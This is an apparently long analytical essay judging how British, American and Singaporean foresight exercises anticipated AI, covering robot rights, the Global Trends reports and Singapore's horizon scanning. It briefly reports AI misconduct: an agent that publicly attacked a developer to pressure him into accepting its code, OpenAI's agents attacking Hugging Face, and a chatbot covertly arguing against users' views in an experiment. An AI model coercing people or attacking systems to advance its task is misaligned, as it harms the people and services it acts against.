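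Accounts differ on how likely the writers thought this was. Satter, reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that the paper did not address the likelihood and put the issue at least 20 years away. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, read the paper itself and reported in *The Rights of Robot* (2007) that it gave a rating of one star out of three and a timescale of "21-50+ years". His account is more reliable because it is more specific, but the stars have no agreed meaning. Winfield guessed, with a question mark, that one out of three might mean 33%.

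Journalists dropped the condition. InformationWeek's *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans* quoted the paper's "if", but its headline made a prediction. techpartner.news' *UK research calls for robot rights* said the paper predicted that fully sentient robots would be commonplace by 2056. Pountain (2012), republishing a column from May 2007, called the paper and a defence report funnier than anything on television. Julian Thompson of Ipsos MORI defended the paper on American radio. In Beard's *Robots have rights too!*, he asked where to draw the line with citizenship if machines come to have a complex understanding of themselves and the world.

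Winfield objected on technical grounds, arguing that robots in 2007 were roughly as intelligent as insects and so far from human-level intelligence that their chance of having human rights within 20 to 50 years was negligible. In *Rights for robots?* (2007), a report of a talk in Bristol, Winfield added that faster computers would not help: "We are decades if not longer from understanding the architecture of intelligence." Winfield accepted that robots might have rights one day, and imagined that a robot able to make a case for them could discuss art, philosophy and mathematics with people and express opinions.

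Winfield has so far been correct about rights, since no country treats AI systems as holders of human rights. The technological forecast was wrong. Language models could hold those discussions within 16 years, although nobody had first worked out the architecture of intelligence. Winfield also assumed that such conversation would come from a sentient machine with hopes and dreams, but philosophers disagree about whether the models that now converse on all these subjects feel anything.

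In April 2007 a group of publicly funded robotics researchers used the paper as the starting point for a public debate in London, announced in *What will the next 50 years bring in robotics research?* (2007). The chair, Noel Sharkey, warned that robots might have to make decisions affecting people's lives long before anyone settled whether they could be conscious. *Attack of the killer robots*, a post on the sceptical legal blog TechnoLlama, summarised the panel's worry as "dumb automated robots" making decisions with little or no human oversight. This was the more urgent problem for public policy, and it would arise whether or not robots could be conscious.

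A serious debate began slightly ahead of the paper's timescale, since twenty years from its publication is December 2026. In late 2024 a group of philosophers and AI researchers argued that companies should prepare for the possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally. Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025, and that August gave some of them the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued the same month that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, partly because people would start campaigning for its rights. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have, which treats their moral status as an open question.

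The Sigma Scan therefore had the order of events right: widespread use of AI came first, and calls to consider its interests followed. It also correctly treated the question as a practical one for governments. It missed other questions largely because it imagined robots. Since a robot is one body in one place, people can ask where it will live and whether it can vote. A language model has no body, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once, or none, which raises the questions of whether each copy would have a vote and whether switching one off would harm it. The debate of 2025 and 2026 has been mostly about welfare, meaning whether a model can suffer or have preferences that deserve weight, and much less about citizenship.

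The paper also did not consider that a machine's plea for rights might be poor evidence that it has feelings. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings, so it can produce a moving plea whether or not it has any. Nor did the paper foresee that some politicians would try to settle the question of AI rights in advance. Utah passed a law in 2024 that bars its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, and an Ohio legislator proposed similar restrictions in 2025.

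### Technologies for economic growth, 2010 to 2013

After the financial crisis, the Government Office for Science turned to technologies that could help the economy. Its *Technology and Innovation Futures*, published in November 2010, drew on interviews and workshops with 180 people from industry, research and other organisations. It identified 53 technologies likely to matter to Britain in the 2020s because the country was good at them, would need them or could sell them in a large market, but it did not include AI among them.

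The Foresight Horizon Scanning Centre's *Technology and Innovation Futures*, a long annex with an entry on each technology, covers artificial intelligence under other names: robotics, very large data sets, and "searching and decision-making", meaning programs that find patterns in data. Its examples are Wal-Mart's stock control and Tesco's loyalty card. According to the annex, few robots outside laboratories could learn or make decisions, and robots still mostly did what had been skilled manual labour. The annex mentions artificial neural networks, then two years from their breakthrough, in a passage on computers made from chemicals.

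Some of the annex came from the Delta Scan. It repeats the sentence about computers that anticipate their users' needs almost word for word, again with an impact expected within ten years. Four years had passed, but the expected wait was no shorter, as also happened with Japan's forecasts for cancer from one survey to the next. The annex also repeats a sentence on new technologies for cooperation. An official who read both documents could have mistaken the repetition for two independent opinions.

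The main report clearly favoured the wrong approach to language. It noted that forecasters in the late 1990s had expected software agents to be booking people's travel by then, but they weren't. Its remedy was the "web of data", an idea promoted by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee. People would label online information so that machines could interpret it. A label would show, for instance, that "Casablanca" in a cinema listing is a film and not a city. The alternative was to apply statistical methods to the web as it was. The report predicted that this would bring better search engines and other gradual improvements, while the web of data could start a "second internet revolution".

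The statistical approach produced language models, which infer from the surrounding words which Casablanca a writer means, without anyone having to label anything. The report remarked that Google managed quite well without the labels, but it treated the method behind that success as the less exciting option. Labelled data was still useful, and the government's decision to open up its own data was sensible for other reasons.

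The Government Office for Science updated the review in *Technology and Innovation Futures* (2012), which kept the aim of finding growth over the next 20 years and revised the earlier list after more interviews and a survey. It had far more influence than any other exercise in this series. According to the office's *Technology and Innovation Futures 2017* (2017), the 2012 update led to the government's choice of "eight great technologies", which received £600 million of public investment, and two more areas later received another £305 million.

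David Willetts, then the science minister, published the pamphlet *Eight Great Technologies* in January 2013. Its chapters cover big data and energy-efficient computing, satellites, robotics and autonomous systems, synthetic biology, regenerative medicine, agricultural science, advanced materials, and energy storage. AI has no chapter of its own, but machine learning appears as a capability of robots. Willetts expected robots able to "learn, adapt and take decisions" to revolutionise the economy and society within 20 years.

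Even without a heading for AI, some of the money for data and robotics will have reached people working on machine learning, and the skills overlap. But the government announced the Alan Turing Institute in 2014 as a national centre for data science, and the institute added AI to its remit only in 2017. A minister who had seen AI as a separate technology in 2013 could have asked for a national centre for AI four years earlier, when Britain already had DeepMind and strong university groups.

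### From robots to AI, 2014 to 2017

The office next commissioned a paper on robotics from Jacques Penders of Sheffield Hallam University, who gathered contributions from robotics researchers across the country. *Robotics Horizon* (Penders, 2014) looks mainly at robots that work near people, on farms and in hospitals and homes. The foreword explains that machine vision, machine learning and AI "are not discussed separately" because an industry roadmap then being prepared would feature such technologies prominently. This was a reasonable division of work, but it left the government's horizon scanning paper without the part of robotics that was changing fastest. The paper is dated February 2014, a month after Google agreed to buy DeepMind.

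Penders asked for clarity about whether robots would replace workers or extend what they could do, and pointed to a coming shortage of nurses. The paper also raised the questions of who controls a robot, how much it may decide for itself and who uses the information it collects. People now ask the same questions about software agents. The paper compared Britain's €60 million share of European robotics money with £8.4 million of core national funding, and recommended a national programme on robots in hospitals and care homes, with the National Health Service as the user. Public support for robotics did increase in the following years, but Willetts had already made it a priority, so little of the increase can be credited to the paper.

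The UK government's blog post *Government reviews the potential benefits offered by emerging technologies* (2015) announced the review for a third edition of *Technology and Innovation Futures* in September 2015. Readers wrote in to ask when they could see it, but the office did not publish it until January 2017. By then AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, and Google's researchers would publish the transformer five months later. The new edition's main finding was that technologies and data sets would increasingly interact and that this would make the country more productive. The finding was true, but too general to help a minister decide which technology to prepare for.

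By then the office had also treated AI as a subject of its own. In November 2016 it published *Artificial intelligence: opportunities and implications for the future of decision making*, a short report for officials and the public. The report explained machine learning and deep learning, so it had the technical approach right, and it considered how government departments might use them. It also covered biased data, decisions that nobody can explain, and who is accountable for such decisions. It left open how many jobs AI would replace because published estimates varied widely. These were good questions about programs that sort, score and recommend, but the report did not prepare readers for a single model that anyone could talk to and that could write, program and give advice.

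In 2017 the government commissioned a review of the AI industry from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti, and in 2018 it agreed a package of public and private support worth about £1 billion. The 2016 report may have helped prompt these steps, but a parliamentary committee had called for action on AI a month before the report appeared, and AlphaGo's victory had made the subject hard to ignore.

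### The British exercises on the five tests

| Exercise | Noticed AI | Technical route | Timing | Consequences | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive systems, 2002–2004 | Yes | Half right | Few dates | Good on agents and liability | Research funding |
| Sigma and Delta scans, 2006 | In a few papers | Hardly discussed | Too early on proactive software, close on rights | Good on assistants, mixed on rights | None traced for AI |
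| *Technology and Innovation Futures*, 2010 and 2012 | Under other names | Wrong on language | Too early on proactive software | Little on AI | £600 million, with no heading for AI |
| *Robotics Horizon*, 2014 | Set aside | Not discussed | No dates for AI | Good questions about control | None traced |
| AI report, 2016 | Yes | Right | No dates | Good on bias and accountability | Possible |

The most perceptive work was not the most influential. Sharpe's warnings about agents came from a project that led in practice to a call for research proposals, while the review that passed over AI guided hundreds of millions of pounds. One reason is that the growth reviews gave ministers a list they could fund, whereas Sharpe gave them legal and regulatory problems that would arise at some unknown time and that no department had to act on.

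The office has since been frank about the outcome. techUK's *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise*, an article about the office's work on a technology trade body's website, calls the release of ChatGPT an example of "technology surprise". The description is fair, even though a Sigma paper had described software of that kind 16 years earlier. That paper was one of 246, it gave no date, and nobody was assigned to watch for signs that it was coming true, so it was unlikely to prepare the government. In 2023 the office tried a different method and wrote scenarios solely about AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates them.

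## The United States' Global Trends reports, 1997 to 2025

*Global Trends*, the best-known American exercise, was written for the people who would run national security under the next president, a narrower readership than that of the British scans. The National Intelligence Council, a small group of senior analysts, published seven editions between 1997 and 2021. They looked up to 20 years ahead, and most came out in the months around an inauguration. The early editions do not discuss AI and the last has a section on it, so the series shows when American intelligence analysts began to take AI seriously and what they imagined it to be.

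### How the council made the reports

In autumn 1996 the National Intelligence Council and a research institute at the National Defense University held a series of conferences with academics, journalists, business people and officials. The resulting report, *Global Trends 2010* (1997), named six trends, from population growth to military technology, and described what the council thought most likely to happen in each region. The council did not try to forecast surprises, because it believed that "genuine discontinuities" were rare. That is a poor assumption about technology, where sharp breaks are what a government most needs to hear about, though it is reasonable for populations, which change slowly.

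The National Intelligence Council spent 15 months on the next edition, *Global Trends 2015* (2000), and drew on 13 conferences about subjects as different as migration and future weapons. It organised the results around seven "drivers", forces it expected to shape events, such as population, the global economy and technology. An appendix set out four alternative futures. The council was fairly confident about population and natural resources, where it could extend existing trends, but called its judgements about science and technology more speculative.

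The circle of contributors grew with each edition. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* says the first report relied mainly on expertise inside the intelligence agencies. By 2021 the council was also talking to high school students in Washington and environmental groups in South America. The 2017 edition, *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress*, explains that the council worked so openly because secrets were "not of much help in peering out beyond a year or two".

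### AI in the first six editions

| Published | Looked ahead to | Place of AI | Date attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2010 | Not among the six trends | None |
| 2000 | 2015 | Not among the technologies discussed | None |
| 2004 | 2020 | Not among the main technologies | None |
| 2008 | 2025 | In a background study, the missing part of service robots | No truly intelligent robots by 2025 |
| 2012 | 2030 | Behind robots, driverless vehicles and data analysis | 2030 for these uses |
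| 2017 | About 2035 | Named, with automation, as a threat to jobs | No firm date |
| 2021 | 2040 | A section of its own | 2040 for most uses |

In 2000 the council wrote about information technology, biotechnology, new materials and nanotechnology. It did well on some of them. For example, it said that hand-held devices might offer wireless internet access almost everywhere by 2015. It also expected "sidewise" development, in which older technologies spread to new uses. The council was thinking mostly of missiles, but one of its examples was new applications for old computer chips. In 2012, the Toronto team that won the ImageNet contest trained its network on graphics chips designed for video games.

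For the 2004 edition, the council consulted hundreds of experts on five continents. It also sponsored a technology study by RAND, an American research organisation, which covered much the same fields as the 2000 edition. In 2020, Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* checked the forecasts and listed 13 things that the council got right, partly right or wrong. The council had foreseen growing rivalry with China and an "America first" movement, but had wrongly expected Russia to remain weak. AI is not on the list. Its absence is evidence about attitudes in 2020 as well as in 2004, since OpenAI released GPT-3 only months after the article appeared.

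### The six disruptive technologies of 2008

To prepare its edition on 2025, the council asked SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, a Californian consultancy, to identify six civilian technologies that could noticeably strengthen or weaken the United States by then. The effect could be geopolitical, military, economic or social, and it could be temporary. SRI's analysts started with 102 candidates, which they discussed online, grouped, described and screened. They published their choice in the National Intelligence Council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008):

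- biogerontechnology, meaning treatments that slow ageing
- materials for storing energy
- biofuels and chemicals made from plants
- clean coal
- service robots
- the internet of things, meaning everyday objects connected to the internet

AI was not one of the six technologies. It appears in the chapter on service robots as the part engineers did not yet know how to make. SRI expected sensors, motors and software platforms to be ready by 2025, but thought "truly intelligent robots" were unlikely by then because AI was difficult. It added that robots would probably not transform geopolitics without "a massive advance in AI technologies".

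SRI's analysts also wrote four scenarios for robots by combining two uncertainties, technical progress and funding. In the boldest, "Autonomous World", robots look after elderly people in Japan, a simple leisure robot helps tidy the house by 2020, and unemployment rises as machines take over manual work. In "Lost Patience", AI makes major advances, but too late to keep investors interested in robots, so companies put the new technology into cars and consumer electronics.

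"Lost Patience" came closest to what happened, because AI did advance faster than robots, and companies put it into other products. But SRI treated this outcome mainly as a disappointment for the robot industry and did not consider how AI without a robot body might affect American power.

The study's predictions about robots themselves have held up well. SRI expected robots' greatest effect to be military, and cheap drones have since changed how armies fight. In one scenario, the American company iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, gives up its household business in 2015 because of Chinese competition. In reality, iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer.

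SRI's analysts therefore misclassified AI. They saw it as an obstacle to a disruptive technology and so did not consider it as one in its own right. As a result, they told the council to watch for changes in robotics funding, Chinese household robots and the first toy robot that could do a useful job. An analyst who followed this advice in 2012 would have had no reason to notice an image-recognition contest.

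### Automation and jobs, 2012 and 2017

The council gave technology much more space in its edition on 2030, published in December 2012. Defense Media Network, a trade publication, noted the "huge emphasis" on technological "game changers" compared with the four earlier reports. The council grouped the technologies under information, manufacturing and automation, resources, and health. It expected robots and self-driving vehicles to spread. It also expected governments and companies to learn more from very large data sets, at the risk of a public backlash against surveillance. These are all uses of AI, but the council did not present AI as the technology they had in common. It also listed eight "black swans", unlikely events that would cause great disruption, including a pandemic and a solar storm, but none of them concerned AI.

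Deep learning had won the ImageNet contest a few weeks earlier, too late for a report that had been in preparation for many months. The council named AI directly in the 2017 edition, which appeared after AlphaGo's victory. It warned that automation and AI could change industries faster than economies could adjust, putting people out of work and preventing poor countries from developing through manufacturing, as they usually do. The council now saw AI as affecting the whole economy, but its concern about factories suggests that it was still thinking mainly of machines that would replace manual workers, as SRI had been.

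### The 2021 edition

World Politics Review's *The U.S. Intelligence Community's Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* dates the release of the seventh edition to 8 April 2021. OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before, so this edition is the closest test of whether the council could recognise general-purpose AI once it existed.

The National Intelligence Council put AI first among three groups of technologies it chose after consulting "technology leaders". *Structural Forces*, the online version of its technology chapter, divides AI into two kinds. Narrow AI solves specific problems, while artificial general intelligence might one day match or exceed a person's ability to understand and learn. A chart in the print version, *Technology*, gives six examples of narrow AI: aircraft autopilots, antilock brakes, email spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles.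 The chart's only comment on general intelligence is that its "emergence and capability are unclear".

The council did not mention language models, and neither of its two categories fit them. GPT-3 had too many uses to meet the chart's requirement that narrow AI "perform one specific task", and it was also far from matching a human being. The council imagined many separate tools and, at some unknown time in the future, a machine as intelligent as a person. It missed the general-purpose models in between, which were already on sale. Its analysts could have found them through public sources. OpenAI had published a long paper on GPT-3, and in September 2020 The Guardian had printed an opinion article that the model wrote.

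The timing was also too cautious. The council expected AI to bring personalised education, better health care and "improved software for everyday tasks" by 2040. People were using general-purpose models for all of these within five years of the forecast. The forecast was technically correct, since "by 2040" includes 2026, but an official could reasonably have concluded from it that there was more time.

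#### Jobs

The council predicted that AI would "transform almost all industries and disrupt the global labor force", and that people would commonly work in teams with machines. The prediction about teams is coming true. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, though only 16% used it daily. The evidence that AI is transforming industries is weaker. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

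The chapter gave little indication of which jobs would change first. The council discussed job losses in detail only for manufacturing and supply chains, but programmers and writers encountered capable AI well before most factory workers did. The council sensibly advised investing in education and retraining but did not say which skills people should learn.

#### Generated media

The council expected companies and other organisations to use deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated videos, for marketing or to promote "a particular narrative". It thought synthetic media might destabilise societies far more than existing disinformation did. Fabricated videos did become cheap to make and common, but the evidence on persuasion is mixed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot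 spent two months covertly arguing against its users' opinions on an economic policy. Opinion moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

The council also overlooked the most common abuse of deepfakes, pornography, because it looked at them as a threat to politics rather than to individuals. This abuse was already widespread when the council wrote. In 2019 the Dutch company Deeptrace had found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, and nearly all of the victims were women. By December 2026 the European Union had banned apps that generate fake nude images of real people.

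#### Rivalry with China

The chapter was strongest on the race for technological leadership, which the council tied to "the broader US-China rivalry" and expected to intensify. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2026 it has also required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

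The council was less accurate about what the two countries would compete for. One of its headings was "Data Will Be King", and it expected the advantage to go to countries and companies that were already collecting and storing data. Its section on AI mentioned computing capability only once, as one of three things that made progress possible. Computing power proved easier than data for a government to restrict, because a few companies make the best chips, while developers could collect much of their training text from the public internet. The council was right that people would fight over who owns data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied.

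#### Loss of control

At the end of the chapter, the council listed "runaway AI" among the existential risks, together with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It deserves some credit for listing the risk in an official document in 2021, but it did not explain the term, so policymakers had nothing to act on. On computer security, the council expected trouble from the growing number of connected devices and thought that AI would improve existing weapons and defences. It did not describe anything like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

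#### The five scenarios

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* ends with five scenarios: "Renaissance of Democracies", "A World Adrift", "Competitive Coexistence", "Separate Silos" and "Tragedy and Mobilization". They differ mainly in how countries deal with one another and with shared problems such as climate change, and none depends on how capable AI becomes.

The National Intelligence Council's *Foreword* explains that the council began with four structural forces (demographics, the environment, economics and technology), partly because it could project them "with a reasonable degree of confidence". It then looked for uncertainty in how people and governments would respond. In 2000 the council had treated technology as more speculative than population. By 2021 it counted both among the forces it could project, although the technology chapter warns that timelines are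 uncertain. As a result, an official could have tested a plan against all five scenarios without learning how it would fare if AI improved quickly.

### Can anyone score the reports?

In September 2012 the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock criticised the series in the magazine Foreign Policy. Tetlock was known for forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give the most accurate probabilities. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) quotes their main argument. Research on expert judgement had found that most experts who forecast events five years ahead did little better than "dart-throwing chimps". Horowitz and Tetlock doubted that anyone could do much better than chance 15 to 20 years ahead. But they thought the council could at least give "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities", and they recommended experiments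 to test whether this would help.

They contrasted the council's 1997 forecast that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, which anyone could check and which came true, with its 2008 forecast of a "multipolar" world by 2025, which readers can argue about indefinitely. The 1997 report also contained clear mistakes, such as the forecasts that North Korea would be transformed within 15 years and that military tension on the peninsula would end. These mistakes were easy to identify because the report committed to a most likely outcome. As the council turned to broad trends and alternative futures, its reports became harder to check for accuracy.

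The 2021 statements on AI have the same weakness. The prediction that AI would "disrupt the global labor force" included no date or measure by which it could be proved wrong. The council also wrote that conditions were ripe for both greater international cooperation and new kinds of competition. Both parts of that statement were true in November 2026, when the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI safeguards and Washington tightened its chip rules. A testable forecast might have given, say, a 30% chance that half of American employees would use AI at work by 2026. Readers could then have seen how much change the council expected and how soon.

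A 2015 directive gives US intelligence agencies a common scale of probability, on which "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80%. The scale is of little use, however, if the event being forecast is vaguely defined.

In *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), Jon Western, a political scientist at Mount Holyoke College, doubted that small gains in accuracy would make the country safer. He argued that accuracy may be the wrong measure, because a government that acts on a forecast may prevent it from coming true, and that precise numbers could give officials a false sense of certainty. He thought the reports were worth keeping because they make analysts state their assumptions, but suspected that they reveal more about the present than about the future.

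The last point fits the record on AI well, as with robots in 2008, jobs in 2017, and deepfakes and China in 2021. The argument about self-defeating forecasts is weaker here, because it would excuse a warning that had led the government to act, and the council did not warn of general-purpose models at all. False certainty is a real danger, but a probability of 30% conveys more doubt than "will", which the council used throughout its section on AI.

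The chairman of the National Intelligence Council wrote in a 2008 commentary that that year's *Global Trends 2025* was "not meant to be an exercise in prediction or crystal ball-gazing". In 2021 the council called the series "an analytic framework" for policymakers early in an administration. That defense applies to the scenarios but not to the technology chapter, where the council made unqualified statements about what AI would do. A framework can also fail by leaving out something important, and this one left out the kind of AI that mattered most over the next five years.

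Horowitz explained such failures more sympathetically to The Washington Times (2012). He said that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, analysts knew the threat from non-state groups was growing, but "there wasn't enough imagination" to foresee an attack of that kind. Twenty years later, the council similarly knew that AI was growing in importance but did not foresee the form it would take.

Few people have examined the series in detail. *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022) presents a study of the 2008 edition by James Wirtz and Roger George, who found several analytical biases in it. They say that scholars and intelligence officers have spent little time working out why some long-range forecasts succeed and others fail. The council reviewed its earlier work and admitted in 2000, for instance, that it had not foreseen the Asian financial crisis. But it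 never published anything like the topic-by-topic assessments that Japan's NISTEP makes of its old surveys.

### The end of the series

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ended the series in August 2025, after the council had drafted an eighth edition. She closed the Strategic Futures Group, the team inside the council that wrote the reports, and did not release the draft. The closure was part of a reorganisation meant to cut the director's office by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year.

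ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gives the reasons. It claims that the group neglected its purpose and that members of a "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. According to the fact sheet, Gabbard's staff reviewed the draft and found that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda contrary to "all of the current President's national security priorities". Gabbard also told IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, to focus on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts.

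Former officials disputed this account. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that some told The New York Times that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on the analysts' professionalism "basically offensive and wrong". A later president could find the series hard to revive, because each edition takes months and analysts have to start it under the previous administration.

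Gabbard charged that the draft breached analytical standards and conflicted with the president's priorities. A breach would be a good reason to withhold a report, but the fact sheet gives no example of one, and outsiders cannot check the charge without the draft. Conflict with the president's priorities is a much weaker reason. The council wrote the reports to show new administrations what they might be overlooking, so some conflict was to be expected.

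In the Straight Arrow account, the critics worry about climate change and other threats to national security, and none of them says that *Global Trends* led to a decision on AI. Sullivan was in office when the government restricted chip exports in 2022, but the 2021 edition had described data as the main prize, so it probably was not the source of that policy. The unpublished draft would have been the first edition since the release of ChatGPT. Without it, the public cannot tell whether the council had considered general-purpose models.

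## Singapore's scenario planning and scanning system

Singapore has had a long-range forecasting team close to its prime minister for three decades, whereas the United States closed its own in 2025. Singapore's officials write mainly for one another and publish only part of their work. In the published work, they recognized early that software would take over professional tasks, but they were still not discussing language models in 2021.

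### How the system grew

Singapore's defence ministry began using scenarios in the late 1980s because it was buying expensive equipment and had to plan 10 to 15 years ahead. In 1995 the government created a Scenario Planning Office in the Prime Minister's Office to do the same for every ministry, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Who We Are*. The first National Scenarios followed in 1997. In one of them, "Hotel Singapore", the country is rich but its residents come and go like guests. Officials have written a new set of scenarios every three to five years since.

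Each set of scenarios took more than two years to write, which is too slow for sudden shocks. The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Conversations for the Future* (2017) gives the example of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that reached Singapore in 2003. In 2004 the government's national security secretariat launched the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, which uses computer tools to search for weak signals.

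The government set up the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009 as an internal think tank for issues that nobody yet considered urgent. It was part of the Prime Minister's Office from the start, and on 1 July 2015 it moved within that office to the new Strategy Group, which coordinates plans across ministries. One official now directs both strategic planning and futures work, so the analysts can easily reach the planners, but they also have to keep some distance from them. The centre likes a description of the oil company Shell's scenario team, which had to be "tolerated but not embraced" by the rest of the organisation.

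More than a dozen agencies were also doing futures work by 2017. The food authority, for example, started scanning in 2010 after the industrial chemical melamine turned up in Chinese milk powder.

### The route of one signal

Tse (2026), in *Honing Our Edge*, says the centre's staff now pick up signals from newsletters, posts on X, videos on the Chinese platform Douyin, outside contacts and colleagues in the ministries. One signal was an AI agent that published an attack on a software developer to shame him into accepting its changes to an open-source project, and later apologised.

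Every Monday the whole team, including interns, spends an hour discussing such items. In one session each person brought a "weird" signal and tried to explain why it was weird. In another they used four questions from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan about any new thing: what does it enhance, what does it make obsolete, what does it bring back, and what does it turn into when pushed to an extreme? The last question suits the agent well, because a program that tries hard enough to get its code accepted may start putting pressure on the people who reject it.

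The team then groups signals that may belong to the same larger change. It uses the groups to start research projects, alert other teams and train officials, and it ranks them with colleagues from outside the centre. The 2017 account describes a more formal version of this stage, in which the centre wrote up five to seven "emerging strategic issues" every quarter and agencies rated each one on its impact across government and on how much it would surprise them. In one cycle, 18 of 40 issues scored high on both, and the centre commissioned deeper research on nine. If an issue concerned a single agency, the centre could hand it to that agency. Senior decision-makers also met every few months to discuss the future. Neither account mentions that ministries had to reply or say what they would do.

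The agent's behaviour was a well-chosen signal. In a small, local event, an AI system pursued its task by acting against a person, and OpenAI's agents did something far more serious when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But Tse published the example on 11 August, after that attack, so outsiders cannot tell whether any ministry received a warning about agents beforehand.

The centre prefers people to AI for finding signals. Tse argues that AI underrates recent and local events because its training data contain little about them. This is fair for a model working from memory, but agents in 2026 can search the internet, and Tse gives no results comparing AI with people. The centre is experimenting with AI to analyse signals that people have found. Its position was firmer in January 2013, when Peter Ho, a former head of the civil service who advises the centre, told a British defence symposium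 that technology "cannot and will never displace human analysis". The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight 2014* (2014) reprints the speech.

### Automation, 2012 to 2014

The trade ministry's futures team studied "The Future of Data" as early as 2007, examining what businesses and society could gain from collecting data on a large scale. The first substantial discussion of AI in the public documents came a few years later, in a set of cards and a follow-up study.

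In 2012 the Centre for Strategic Futures collected more than 300 ideas from experts, academics and officials and reduced them to a set of about 50 cards called the *Future Deck*. One card, "Automation of High-End Jobs", predicted that the next wave of automation would affect accounting, finance, sales, marketing and legal services rather than factories. This was a better forecast than that of the US National Intelligence Council, which in 2017 was still worried mainly about manufacturing.

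The same card advised people to learn what machines could not do: ask the right questions, solve unexpected problems and program machines. The advice to learn programming was bad, because programming was one of the first professional skills that general-purpose models acquired.

The cards also contain a few numbers that readers can check, most of them taken from other sources. One card cited a 2008 American workshop report for the forecast that computers were likely to displace 60% of existing jobs by 2030. Nothing so far suggests displacement on that scale. About 2% of Singapore's workforce was unemployed in 2025, though low unemployment does not refute the forecast, because new jobs can replace old ones. A card about driverless cars repeated a forecast that 30% of cars would be "intelligent" by 2019. That was far too optimistic, unless "intelligent" meant something much weaker than driverless.

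A card on online education describes a Stanford course on artificial intelligence that had 23,000 online students, 248 of whom got perfect scores. The centre took these numbers as a sign that universities were changing, and they were also an early sign of how many people wanted to work on AI.

In mid-2013 every ministry voted on the issues that worried it most. Several agencies rated automation, among other issues, as high in impact and low in preparedness. *Foresight 2014* describes the study that followed. This time the centre named machine learning and mobile robots as the sources of the change. It set out with the Ministry of Manpower to repeat for Singapore a 2013 study in which the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each occupation within about 20 years.

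Frey and Osborne thought three kinds of work would resist automation: handling objects in untidy places such as homes, creative work, and work that depends on social skills such as persuasion and care. They have been right about the first. Language models and image generators have since taken on much creative work. Persuasion has also proved easier to automate than they expected, as Velez and colleagues showed in their experiment with an openly argumentative chatbot. A Singaporean who trained for a creative career because of this list would have been less safe from automation than Frey and Osborne predicted.

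### The driving forces for 2035 and 2040

The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Driving Forces Cards 2035* (2016) grew out of the next set of National Scenarios, to which more than 80 officials contributed. Each card describes the current situation, what the centre thought it knew and what it did not know. The card on "human substitution" covers driverless vehicles, algorithms that replace lawyers, and AI that takes the place of friends and romantic partners. The last example was a good one to show officials, because millions of people now talk to AI companions, although Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice already had a large following in China in 2016.

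The card cites IBM's Watson as evidence of progress and describes it as already matching or beating doctors at diagnosis. Watson disappointed hospitals, and IBM sold most of its health business in 2022. AI did become good at diagnosis, but through general-purpose models. The foreword to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight 2017* (2017) was also premature in saying that AI and other technologies were already "upending current economic structures". Nine years later, most companies in McKinsey's survey still reported that AI had not affected their profits.

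In 2021 the Centre for Strategic Futures identified 17 driving forces for 2040 and grouped them under five themes. GPT-3 had been available for more than a year, but the overview of the themes doesn't mention language models. Its examples of conversational machines are Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. It describes blue-collar work as hollowed out while highly skilled workers prosper. The 2012 card on professional work was closer to what happened.

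The overview does include the most important number in AI at the time. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling every 3.4 months. The centre put this under "Physical constraints are inescapable" and discussed it as a problem of energy and carbon emissions. It correctly expected AI to need a great deal of electricity, and Singapore had already paused approvals for new data centres in 2019. But developers were paying for the computing power because it made their models better, and the overview does not discuss what the models would be able to do if the growth continued.

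These documents discuss several forms of Singapore's dependence on foreign technology. In 2016 the centre asked whether the country had enough "home-grown tech talent" to attract large digital companies. In 2021 it noted that four American companies controlled 67% of the world's cloud infrastructure, which many governments rely on. Neither document considers dependence on other countries' AI models or on the chips that train them. The Civil Service College's *AI, Technology & Singapore* does warn that small states are vulnerable when great powers use their influence over the supply of advanced chips. It also mentions laws that control access to technology, so the problem already existed when it was written.

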